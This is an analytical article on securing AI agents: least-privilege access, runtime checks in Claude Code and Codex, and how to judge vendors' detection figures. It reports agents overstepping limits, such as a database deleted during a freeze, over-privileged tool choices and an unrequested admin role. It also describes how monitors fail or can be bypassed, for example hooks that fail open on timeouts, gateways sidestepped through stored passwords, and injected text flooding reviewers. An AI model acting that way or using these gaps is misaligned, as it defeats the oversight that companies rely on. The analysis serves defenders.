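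Writing such rules requires knowing what the agent will need. The maker of an ordinary phone app can work out which files it uses and ask for access to those. But a language model can do many different things, so *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats it as representing "all possible programs at once". The US standards agency NIST had no settled answer either. In a draft for public comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when the company deploying it may not be able to predict what actions it will need to take.

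Companies can't rely on the model to limit its own access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents would pick a tool with broader access when a more limited one was enough. Mainstream agents often did so across eight domains, especially after a tool temporarily failed. Extra training substantially reduced the behaviour. A company that only buys access to a model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can block the agent from using the more powerful tool.

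### Agents that borrow their user's access

The easiest way to connect an agent is to let it use the account of the person it works for. A developer's account at the retailer may open the code repository, the payroll site, a shared drive and several systems from old projects. An agent diagnosing an order fault needs perhaps two of these, but with the developer's login it can reach them all. The retailer can't block the agent from payroll without also blocking the developer, because the payroll site receives the same login from both.

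Michael Scott, security chief of the data company Immuta, argues that agents should be trusted less than their users. In Zorz (2026), *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Scott says that agents may use resources the user never meant them to touch, and may do a task in ways nobody expected when granting access. One agent may also serve several employees with different permissions, so it isn't obvious whose access it should have.

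An agent with its own account can cause the reverse problem. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which the employee could not have done alone. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with less access misuses.

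The remedy for both problems is to give the agent its own identity and, when it acts for someone, to allow only what both the agent and that person may do. The update agent then can't delete logs for an employee who isn't allowed to delete them, and the coding agent can't open payroll even though the developer can. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends separate identities with temporary, narrow credentials, so that access ends with the task. Separate identities take more work to set up than a shared login, especially with older systems that can't distinguish an agent from its user.

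### Agents that start other agents

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, which may do the same. If each one passes on its full access, an agent that only has to summarise a document could be able to issue refunds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes limiting a sub-agent to the authority its subtask requires. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. Without that record, an investigator may be able to tell that a trusted agent approved a payment but not which agent or person started the chain.

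Companies can also split the combination Willison describes across separate agents. The retailer could have one agent read email and another look up records and send replies. This helps only if the retailer limits what passes between them. If the reading agent forwards a free-text summary, the summary may include the planted instruction. If it can send only an order number and one of ten complaint categories, it can't pass on the instruction, but it also can't pass on an unusual question from a real customer.

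Sub-agents make discovery harder because they may exist for only a few minutes. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that companies keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent not on it. This extends default-deny from actions to agents, so a company can keep unknown agents out of important systems without having to find them all. But an agent that uses an employee's login will still get in, since it looks like the employee.

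### Written instructions and technical limits

Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise against relying on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task, to set all these limits. In guidance written with three AWS specialists, they warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. If the retailer tells its agent to show customers only their own orders, the agent may still show more in response to a persuasive message. Rittenhouse and Johnson would have the database return only the records the user may see, so the model never receives the others. They consider default-deny on tool calls the most important design choice.

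AWS sells tools for controlling access, so it benefits from this advice, but independent evidence supports it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* found that instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection when tools temporarily failed. The Replit agent deleted a database during a freeze that existed only as an instruction. Written instructions are still useful because they make many errors less likely and cover matters that access rules can't express, such as stopping to ask when a request seems odd.

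### What tight permissions cost

Limits like these can make an agent much less useful. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much avoiding Willison's combination restricts what agents can do. Customer service, purchasing and sales all involve private data, messages from strangers and replies to them. Chuvakin and Kaganovich, who favour guardrails over bans, call autonomy the "core value" of agents.

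The objection is strongest for open-ended work. The customer service agent handles a few kinds of request, so the retailer can write rules for most of them and send the rest to a person. A developer investigating an unfamiliar fault can't say in advance which logs and databases the agent will need. Granting access for one task at a time helps but causes more interruptions. Software can also derive the permissions from the user's request, but an ambiguous or manipulated request may make them too broad.

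ASD's ACSC and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the customer service agent, because customer records are sensitive. The advice makes more sense for a power station than for a shop that loses money when emails go unanswered.

Restrictions that interfere with work can also make agents harder to find. Chuvakin and Kaganovich say that blocking earlier AI tools often led employees to use more unapproved ones. If the retailer's approved agent refuses too many reasonable requests, a developer may install another on a personal laptop, where the company cannot see or limit it. The retailer should track how often its rules block legitimate work, as well as how many attacks they stop.

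## Checking an action before it runs

Even an agent with tight permissions has some access it could misuse. A runtime check evaluates an agent's action while the agent is working, before the action takes effect or just after. Mint sells such checks, and the makers of the best-known coding agents build their own.

### One deletion, from proposal to record

Suppose the retailer's developer tells the coding agent that a sales report counts some orders twice and asks it to fix this. The agent finds that an import ran twice at 2 a.m. and left 312 duplicate rows in the live orders database. It proposes a tool call that would delete every row written between 2:00 and 2:10. The developer has not mentioned deleting anything, and 19 genuine orders arrived during those ten minutes.

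The harness can hold the call while other software examines it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets companies attach their own programs, called hooks, to do this. The harness passes the hook a description of the call, and the hook can return "deny". Anthropic's example is a short script that blocks any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders without confirmation. The retailer could write a similar script that looks for `DELETE`.

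A command to delete database rows doesn't show whether the database is live, whether the developer wants the rows deleted or whether a backup exists. A reviewer needs that context to judge the command well, and the two leading makers of coding agents, Anthropic and OpenAI, supply different amounts of it. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions, according to *Permission modes*. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups, but not the results of those calls. In OpenAI's Codex, the reviewer also receives relevant results and the agent's visible updates, according to *Auto-review*. It can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does.

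Claude Code's classifier would therefore receive a deletion that the developer never requested, but not the query results that explain it. Codex's reviewer might detect that the command covers 331 rows when only 312 are duplicates, but it would also receive any text an attacker had planted in those orders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company removes results mainly to keep such text away from the classifier. Anthropic also removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't use them to influence the classifier into a bad decision. Without this information, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found a target's name in a query or made it up.

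The judge then compares the call with the company's policies and the developer's request. For Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes a general request from explicit intent. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite the code's shared history, but asking for that specific operation does. By the same reasoning, a request to fix a report would not authorise deleting live orders, though a message telling the agent to delete the 312 duplicates might authorise deleting only those rows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades incidents on a ten-point scale of harm, on which deleting rows from a live database scores 7.

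If the check blocks the call, the harness gives the agent the reason so it can try something safer, such as changing the report to skip duplicates or writing a more precise deletion for the developer to run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials in OpenAI's internal use. An agent could also look for another way to delete the same rows, but both products instruct it not to and limit repeated attempts. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex, as OpenAI documented it in May 2026, interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

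The check can also leave the decision to a person. The developer knows what the request meant, so this should be the best option, but only if they read the prompt. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and a plan gives people more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't measure carelessness. Still, a developer who has approved 50 commands that morning may well approve the deletion too. A prompt that gives the number of rows and names the live database would help more than one that shows only the command.

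The check should record every call, whether allowed or blocked, along with the person behind it, the evidence the judge received and the verdict. Investigators will find the mistakes in the records of allowed calls. Claude Code lists recent denials with the rule each one matched. The list omits actions blocked because the classifier gave no usable answer, so an administrator investigating a run of failures has to search the session itself. Codex keeps the reviewer's transcripts on the user's computer by default. Mint Security promises to record every action and link the records, so that a security team can trace a deletion back to what led to it.

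### Where the check can sit

A check's position determines what it can inspect and what happens when it breaks. A check "fails open" if actions still run when it breaks and "fails closed" if they stop.

| Position | What it sees | Can it stop the deletion in time? | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | The proposed call and often the conversation behind it | Yes | Open or closed, depending on the program and its settings |
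| On the device | Programs, files and network connections | Often, but a deletion can look like any other database traffic | A monitor may fail open, while a sandbox's limits usually stay in place |
| In a gateway between agent and tools | Every call that passes through it, but not always the conversation | Yes, if the agent has no other route | Usually closed, because the agent loses its connection to the tools |
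| In logs read afterwards | Whole sessions, often including results | No | Actions continue, possibly without a record |

Capsule Security, the Tel Aviv startup with the $7 million seed round, checks an agent's action just before the tool call. Security Boulevard's *Capsule Security Emerges From Stealth to Secure AI Agents at Runtime* describes its open-source software, ClawGuard, as a checkpoint that assesses the agent's intent. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, says customers need no gateway or browser extension to use it. Software can only infer intent from the evidence it receives, such as the request, the call and perhaps earlier steps. In the retailer's case, that evidence is enough to show that the deletion goes beyond the request.

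If a check inside the agent program fails, the action may still run, which buyers may not expect. In 2025 documentation for Claude Code's hooks, Anthropic specified that a script blocks an action if it ends with error code 2, but not if it ends with other error codes. According to Armadillo, an unofficial guide, a lost connection or a timeout doesn't block the action either when a hook consults a web service, and the default time limit is ten minutes. If the retailer's check ran on a vendor's server and used such a hook, an outage at the vendor would let the deletion through.

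The retailer could prevent this with a local script that contacts the server and returns code 2 if the server doesn't answer. An outage would then stop the retailer's agents, which is tolerable for deletions but hard to justify for reading a file. Claude Code's own classifier fails closed, meaning that an action doesn't run if the classifier returns no verdict.

On the device, Codex relies on a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces whatever the model outputs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that by default the agent has no network access and is typically confined to the current project's files. The orders database is on another machine, so the agent would have to request approval before connecting. Once the retailer allows the connection, both lookups and deletions can pass, because the sandbox doesn't distinguish between them.

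Bitdefender's AI Guardian, another tool that runs on the device, is free for Macs. *The agent itself has become its own entity to secure* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI Guardian gives an explicit verdict before an agent acts and targets prompt injection, altered MCP tools and unauthorised use of credentials. A tool on a laptop can't supervise the agents that a company runs in the cloud, and those agents may have the widest access.

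A gateway handles the traffic between agents and tools. MintMCP, which is unrelated to Mint Security, sells one that keeps credentials, access policies and audit records in one place. If only the gateway holds the database password, the agent has to connect through the gateway. But if the password is also in a configuration file on the developer's laptop, the agent can bypass the gateway by using an ordinary database program. A gateway may also receive the deletion command without the developer's message. It could then limit the number of rows deleted, but it couldn't check whether anyone had asked for the deletion.

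Reading logs afterwards won't prevent the loss of the 19 orders, but it may reveal the loss while a backup still exists. Logs are better suited to detecting harm that builds up over several permitted steps, such as the missing accounting backups described earlier. They also allow slower, more thorough analysis, because no agent is waiting for the result.

Microsoft's Guardian Agents can change an agent's limits over time. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they investigate why an agent's risk has changed, then recommend or apply containment, while people keep control of consequential decisions. If the retailer's agent tried two unauthorised deletions, such a system might restrict it to read-only access until someone investigated, which would stop a third attempt however the agent worded it. Microsoft combines this with "deterministic controls",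 which always give the same answer to the same input, so enforcement doesn't depend on a model's judgement each time.

It is less clear where Mint checks an agent's actions. Its AWS Marketplace listing advertises "contextual runtime security" that stops risky actions before they execute on laptops, in business software and in the cloud. Those three settings probably need different connections, which the listing does not describe. Stanciuc reports that Bay, a rival that raised $50 million in November, also checks actions before they run. A buyer comparing the two should ask where each product makes its check for each kind of agent, and what happens to a call waiting to be checked when the vendor's service is down.

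### Rules, guard models and general models

The simplest check is a fixed rule. It takes almost no time, and its result is the same every time and can't be changed by argument. Anthropic recommends centrally managed deny rules for anything that must never run, because Claude Code applies them before the classifier and users can't override them.

A rule matches what its author wrote, which may differ from what they meant. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with `git push` misses the same command with an option between `git` and `push`. The retailer's rule against `DELETE` would miss `TRUNCATE`, which empties a whole table. The rule might also stop developers from clearing test data, unless it could tell the two databases apart.

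People also write rules that are much too broad, usually to avoid interruptions. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed whole interpreters such as Python. An agent allowed to run any Python program can use one to delete the orders. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI. Claude Code ignores these broad rules while the classifier is on.

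A guard model is a model, usually small and fast, trained to judge whether another model's action is risky. It learns from examples, so it can recognise a deletion in a form that no rule covers. Superagent, a security startup, released one in October 2026 with 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Customers can download it or use it over the internet. Guard models are likely to be weakest on unusual cases. A model trained on thousands of deletions may still lack the information that "orders_old" is the retailer's live table.

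A large general model can more easily use that kind of information because the retailer can explain it in ordinary language. It can also compare an action with the purpose of a request. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the assignment because it didn't match the request. A fixed rule could have banned the role, but it would also have blocked an administrator who needed it.

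Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking, with low reasoning, as the reviewer. Claude Code's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. These choices suggest that a small model can't simply replace a large one, although a small model trained on enough relevant cases might close the gap. But general models cost more to run and can give different answers to similar cases.

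Companies can combine several kinds of checks. Claude Code applies rules first, then lets through most reads and edits to the project's own files, and sends most of the rest to the classifier. When Anthropic introduced the system, the classifier worked in two stages. It first gave a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt, then reasoned at length only about the calls it had flagged. This let it clear routine commands quickly and examine doubtful ones, such as the deletion, more closely.

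### How much time Mint's System 1 models could save

Mint addresses the delay with its System 1 AI models, presumably named after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for quick, intuitive thinking. *Mint Security Raises $35M* attributes the models to an in-house research lab. According to Faisal, Mint says the models can answer about 12 security questions in less than a second and are up to 15 times as fast as conventional checks that rely on large language models.

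For the deletion, the questions might include whether the database is live, whether anyone can undo the deletion and whether the request covers it. If the models answer each question separately, the retailer could write finer policies, such as blocking an irreversible action on a live system but asking a person about a reversible one.

Speed matters because the agent normally waits for the verdict. An illustrative session of 200 tool calls, with ten seconds of the agent's own work per call, would last about 33 minutes without any checks. Checks of 0.5 seconds each would add 100 seconds, or 5%. Checks that took 15 times as long, at 7.5 seconds each, would add 25 minutes, or 75%. Few developers would notice the shorter delay, but many would look for a way to switch off checks that caused the longer one.

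The difference shrinks if only some calls need checking. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. At that rate, a session of 200 calls would need about 14 reviews, which would take seven seconds at Mint's assumed speed and 108 seconds at the slower speed. The saving falls from over 23 minutes to less than two.

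Mint's speed is therefore most useful to a company that wants every call checked. One reason to check every call is that a data leak often starts with a read, and a system that allows reads without checking them may not detect the problem until the agent tries to send something. But a company that trusts its sandbox would gain little.

The figure of 15 also depends on what Mint compared its models with, which Faisal does not report. If the slower check asked a large model 12 questions one after another, at 0.6 seconds each, it would take 7.2 seconds. Putting all 12 in one request, or sending them at the same time, could take a fraction of that with the same model. "Up to" also describes the best case, not the typical one. Buyers could time both kinds of check on their own agents, including the trip to the vendor's servers and back, though this wouldn't measure how many dangerous actions each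 check catches.

### The controls built into Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code has several modes. In Manual mode it asks the user before most edits, commands and network connections. In auto mode the classifier decides instead of the user, and another mode removes nearly all checks. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 and has since extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan. Organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

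Codex has separate settings for what the agent can reach and when it must ask for approval. OpenAI offers three common approval policies: ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when the agent needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. A company using Codex also chooses whether requests go to the user, which is the default, or to the automatic reviewer. Under the "never ask" policy, the agent sends no requests to the reviewer.

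The reviewer doesn't examine actions that the sandbox already permits. When Codex uses a database through an MCP server, each tool's labels or the company's settings determine whether it requests approval. If the retailer had pre-approved a general query tool because developers mostly used it for lookups, the deletion might run without review. Internally, OpenAI also uses network rules that allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

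OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because an agent trained to complete tasks may treat an approval as one more obstacle. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate decision is easier to test and improve. The same concern arises when an agent delegates work. If the retailer's agent told a sub-agent to delete the duplicates, that instruction would appear where a user's message normally does, so the deletion would look authorised. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks the instruction before the sub-agent starts, then checks the sub-agent's actions and final report.

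Auto mode would also have treated the code freeze in the Replit incident differently. Claude Code's classifier treats a statement such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions until the user withdraws it, even if the agent concludes that the condition no longer applies. But the classifier looks for that statement in the conversation at every check, and when a session grows too long for the model, the harness condenses the earlier parts. If the condensed version omits the freeze, the protection is lost. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to add a deny rule.

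Neither company says its reviewer is enough for the most serious actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, which would include the retailer's deletion. OpenAI warns that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. A retailer using both products must also maintain two sets of policies and two kinds of record, which helps explain the appeal of a single outside monitor.

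### What the monitor learns about the company

A monitor may need the developer's messages, the command and some of the query results to judge the deletion well. These can contain customers' names, unreleased code and, if the agent typed it into the command, the database password. AWS Marketplace lists Mint as software delivered over the internet, so some of this material presumably leaves the customer's systems. A break-in at the vendor could then expose many companies' data.

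The model makers also treat such records as sensitive. Claude Code's default rules group session transcripts with login keys and browser profiles. The classifier blocks the agent from putting the contents of any of these in a code repository or a public post unless the user has named both the source and the destination.

One protection is to replace sensitive values before the monitor sees them. The security company WitnessAI has a product that swaps credentials and personal details for stand-ins in real time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This would do little harm in the retailer's case, since the judge needs to know how many rows the command deletes, not whose orders they are. But stand-ins could hide an error that depends on the values themselves, such as when a customer service agent is about to send one customer's address to another.

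The retailer could keep its data in-house by running a downloadable guard model, such as Superagent's, on its own machines, but it would need suitable hardware and staff to maintain it. An outside monitor adds another company that the retailer has to trust. The reviewers built into Claude Code and Codex avoid this, because the model's maker usually receives the conversation anyway.

Logging everything an agent does also reduces employees' privacy, because the log is a detailed record of the person using the agent, including their questions, mistakes and working hours. On its home page, Mint invites customers to ask "Who's using which agent and how?" and offers a daily plan in which threats are "mapped to users and assets". A security team needs this information to find the owner of a misbehaving agent, but a manager could also use it to rank developers by how often they ask for help.

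Some countries restrict this kind of monitoring. In Germany, for instance, works councils have a legal say over introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Employees who feel watched may also move to personal accounts, which the company cannot check. But the records can also protect employees, for example by clearing a developer whose agent followed planted instructions.

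The retailer could keep full conversations only for flagged calls and restrict who may open them. It could also delete everything else after 30 days, but that would conflict with another of Mint's promises, to spot patterns across sessions. In the accounting backups case, more than a month passed between the agent's first step and the loss, so the record of that step would be gone. Keeping a list of actions for longer, without the conversations, would preserve most of that evidence and reveal much less about the employees.

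## What the detection figures mean

Mint says its system catches 99% of serious threats and sends fewer than 10% of routine agent actions for human review, Faisal reports. Agents take far more harmless actions than dangerous ones, so a system with these error rates could raise about a thousand false alarms for every real threat.

### From detection rate to precision

The detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check flags. Mint's 99% is a detection rate for the threats it considers serious. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the check flags. Mint's 10% review figure is probably a ceiling on this rate, but it leaves out any harmless actions that the software blocks without asking anyone.

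A security team can't work out from these two rates alone what share of flagged actions will be dangerous. That share, called precision, also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous. The base rate varies between companies, even if they use the same software.

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

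The numerator is the share of all actions that are both dangerous and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all actions that are harmless but flagged.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the retailer's agents carry out 1,000,000 actions in a month and 100 of them are serious threats, a base rate of 0.01%. A check with a 99% detection rate catches 99 of the threats. At Mint's 10% ceiling, it also flags 99,990 of the 999,900 harmless actions, so only about one flag in 1,000 is a real threat. If a person spends 30 seconds on each flag, reviewing the harmless actions takes about 833 hours, or a month of full-time work for five employees.

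At a false alarm rate of 1%, the check flags 9,999 of 999,900 harmless actions. Only about one flag in 100 marks a harmful action, and reviewing the false alarms takes 83 hours at about 30 seconds each.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch the one remaining threat, but the reviewers would still spend 833 hours on false alarms, and only about one flag in 1,000 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 9% would save them 83 hours. When threats are this rare, precision is roughly the detection rate times the base rate, divided by the false alarm rate. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold therefore makes each flag about ten times as likely to be real. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a thousandth of Mint's ceiling.

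The missed threat could be the one that wipes the customer database, which would harm the retailer far more than losing 83 hours of someone's time. The last percentage point of detection might be worth that time if reviewers reliably recognised every real threat they saw, but with 99 threats among 100,000 flags, they will probably miss some.

Mint's real numbers may be better than this. "Fewer than 10%" could mean 2%. Even at the full 10%, about one flag in 100 would be a real threat at a company under heavier attack, with 1,000 serious actions in the million. False alarms also tend to repeat, so one exception for a nightly import might remove thousands of them.

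### What a reviewer adds

Anthropic tested how well people spot a dangerous command among routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), while Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

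The retailer's reviewers would stop about 13 of the 99 threats that the check had flagged if they did as well as the average tester, and about five if they did only as well as the tired ones. Security analysts should do better, because reviewing alerts is their job and they know that software has already found something odd. The testers worked in a made-up environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic benefits from showing that its classifier beats people. Still, an analyst who has just cleared 900 harmless flags has good reason to expect that the next one is harmless too.

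The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers might have added more if the commands had been subtler, because knowing the project helps with those.

A slower model can take over some of the reviewing, as the second stage of Claude Code's classifier does. In Anthropic's tests, the quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage's reasoning cut this to 0.4%. But the reasoning also cleared some dangerous actions, which raised the share of real overreach that got past the check from 6.6% to 17%.

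### What a buyer would need to know

To judge the 99% figure, a buyer would need to know what Mint tested its models on, who decided which actions were dangerous, what counted as serious, whether the attackers had adapted to the check, and whether "review" means a person or a slower model. Faisal answers only the last question, by referring to human review. Stanciuc reports that Mint's models are meant to reduce alerts but gives no detection figures. Mint Security's home page had no error rates or test results either in August 2026.

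Detection rates can easily differ by several points depending on the test. Anthropic's quick stage caught 98.2% of 1,000 artificial data leaks but 93.4% of 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions. After the reasoning stage, the figures were 94.3% and 83%. Mint's 99% is close to the quick stage's rate on artificial leaks, so it is believable for a fast check on that kind of test, but it would be remarkable on real overreach.

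A tool can also score higher because some of its rules fit the particular test. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a tool for intercepting agents' actions, discloses that four of the tool's rules matched made-up names in the test scenarios. The tool reached the right verdict 97.0% of the time with those rules and 95.0% without them. The paper reports the lower figure as its main result.

Detection rates from small tests are also imprecise. A check that misses one threat in a test of 100 scores 99%, but its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 95%. The same score on 10,000 threats would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. Anthropic's 17% miss rate on real overreach is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

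Someone also has to decide which test actions are dangerous, and software does this badly without supervision. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, an automated checker produced 31 findings about the agents' messages. A person reviewing them blind rejected all 31 as false alarms. If Mint used a language model to label its test actions and nobody checked the labels, the 99% might partly measure how often two models agree.

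Anthropic took its 52 dangerous actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where someone or something had flagged it later. The test therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

A check can miss any failure that the test doesn't count as "serious" without lowering its score. According to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), guard models and their benchmarks focus mainly on whether an agent does something forbidden, and less on whether it fails to do something required. Suppose the retailer's customer service agent must report every complaint about an overheating kettle to the safety team. If it answers the customer politely but never files the report, each of its actions is harmless and a typical check has nothing to flag. If Mint's test covered only forbidden actions, this failure wouldn't count against the 99%.

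A detection rate also falls when attackers learn what the check overlooks. Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find where Claude Code's classifier failed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to be unusually hard to detect, so ordinary use should produce fewer misses, but a determined attacker would also choose attacks that are hard to detect.

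Another test that Anthropic commissioned shows that results depend on the model being attacked. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three recent Claude models in Claude Code, and none of the attacks succeeded while the classifier was on. Without it or any other added safeguard, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so the models resisted almost all the attacks on their own. The attacks had been prepared against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. An attacker who could practise against the tested models with the classifier on might do better.

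### Published tests of similar checks

Few published tests give both error rates for checks on agents' actions. The table sets some of them beside Mint's claim.

| Check | Tested on | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mint | Not given in the launch coverage | 1% of serious threats | Under 10% |
| Claude Code, quick stage | 52 dangerous and 10,000 ordinary actions from real use | 6.6% | 8.5% |
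| Claude Code, both stages | The same actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| AgentTrust's own tool | Its own benchmark | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| A list of 50 forbidden patterns | AgentTrust's benchmark | 88.4% | 0% |

Anthropic and the developers of AgentTrust were testing their own products, as Mint presumably was, so none of the rows is independent evidence. The test material also differs between rows, so small gaps mean little. The rows do show that a check can score very well on one error rate while being nearly useless on the other. The list of forbidden patterns never raised a false alarm because it recognised so little. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for policing language models, flagged 96.2% of harmless actions, including routine commands such as checking the state of a code repository. The developers of AgentTrust had adapted the toolkit to judge actions, and it might have done better in the role its makers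 intended.

In the retailer's month of 1,000,000 actions, Claude Code's two stages would catch 83 of the 100 threats and flag about 4,000 harmless actions, so about one flag in 49 would mark a real threat. Mint at its ceiling would catch 16 more threats but flag about 96,000 more harmless actions. That is 50 hours of review for each extra threat caught, which is little time if it prevents the loss of a live database but a lot if it prevents a misplaced file.

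Anthropic examined misses behind its 17% figure. In most of them, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a developer might approve one deletion, and the classifier would treat that as consent to a larger one. Mint would face the same problem, and its models' speed doesn't help with it.

An outside test of Claude Code produced much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that it was hard to tell whether the user had authorised an action. Claude Opus, with human verification, judged 253 actions. Claude Code's check missed 115 of the 142 it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (19.8%). Because it blocked harmless actions about as often as forbidden ones, a block was no evidence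 that an action was forbidden.

Many of those 253 actions never reached the classifier, because Claude Code's fixed rules let them through. Among the 160 that the classifier was meant to judge, it missed 70.3% of the forbidden actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, so the conclusion is the same. The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary work, where most requests are clearer. But a company would want a monitor's help with ambiguous requests, and the coverage of Mint doesn't indicate how many of them the company's test included.

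*StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model that judges each tool call, helps explain where the errors come from. It examines all 575 of the model's mistakes on a set of benchmarks, of which 307 were false alarms and 268 were misses. Harmless uses of sensitive tools accounted for 43.6% of the false alarms. In another 25.7%, the agent had met something suspicious but handled it safely. A check prone to the same errors would often flag the retailer's coding agent just for querying the live orders database, which is a normal part of its work.

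Prompt injection makes the errors worse. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that most guard models performed well when a malicious user had asked for the harmful action, but much less well when planted text had caused it. Planted text earlier in a session also led many of them to flag harmless actions that followed. Several had a high detection rate in these cases only because they flagged so much. An attacker could fill the reviewers' queue with false alarms by planting crude injections that no agent would follow.

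A guardrail with a narrower job can have a low false alarm rate. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in three commercial-grade agent frameworks. Its guardrail corrected 19.9% of the agents' failures, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Most of these failures were ordinary errors, such as choosing the wrong tool or omitting a necessary call, so the result isn't directly comparable with Mint's. Still, the guardrail makes a different tradeoff from Mint's, because it rarely interrupts agents but leaves most failures uncorrected.

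### How many alerts turn out to be real

The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) analyses about 16.9 million alerts from companies' security operations centres, the teams that investigate security alerts. AI tools and agents triggered about 73,000 of them, or 0.43%. AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026. The analysts classed 94.1% of these AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02% as real attacks.

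The article carries the news site's own byline but refers to "our system" and to anonymized customers, so the data probably come from a security firm that handles alerts for its clients. Such a firm chooses which alerts to include and how to sort them, and it gains if readers conclude that they need help with large numbers of unimportant alerts. The direction of the trend is easier to believe than the exact percentages, since companies were adopting agents quickly over those months.

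The 94.1% is the share of alerts that were harmless, which means a precision of about 6%. It is not the false alarm rate, which can't be calculated because the analysts don't report how many harmless actions triggered no alert. Even if a tool flags only one harmless action in a million, 94% of its alerts can be harmless when real threats are rarer still.

The alerts' precision also depends on what counts as a threat. The analysts' "risks" include a coding agent running with its safeguards switched off, which is dangerous but hasn't yet hurt anyone. If such risks count, about one alert in 17 was useful. If only confirmed attacks count, about 15 alerts in the whole set were useful, or one in 5,000. Mint could likewise raise or lower its precision a great deal by changing what it calls serious, without changing its software.

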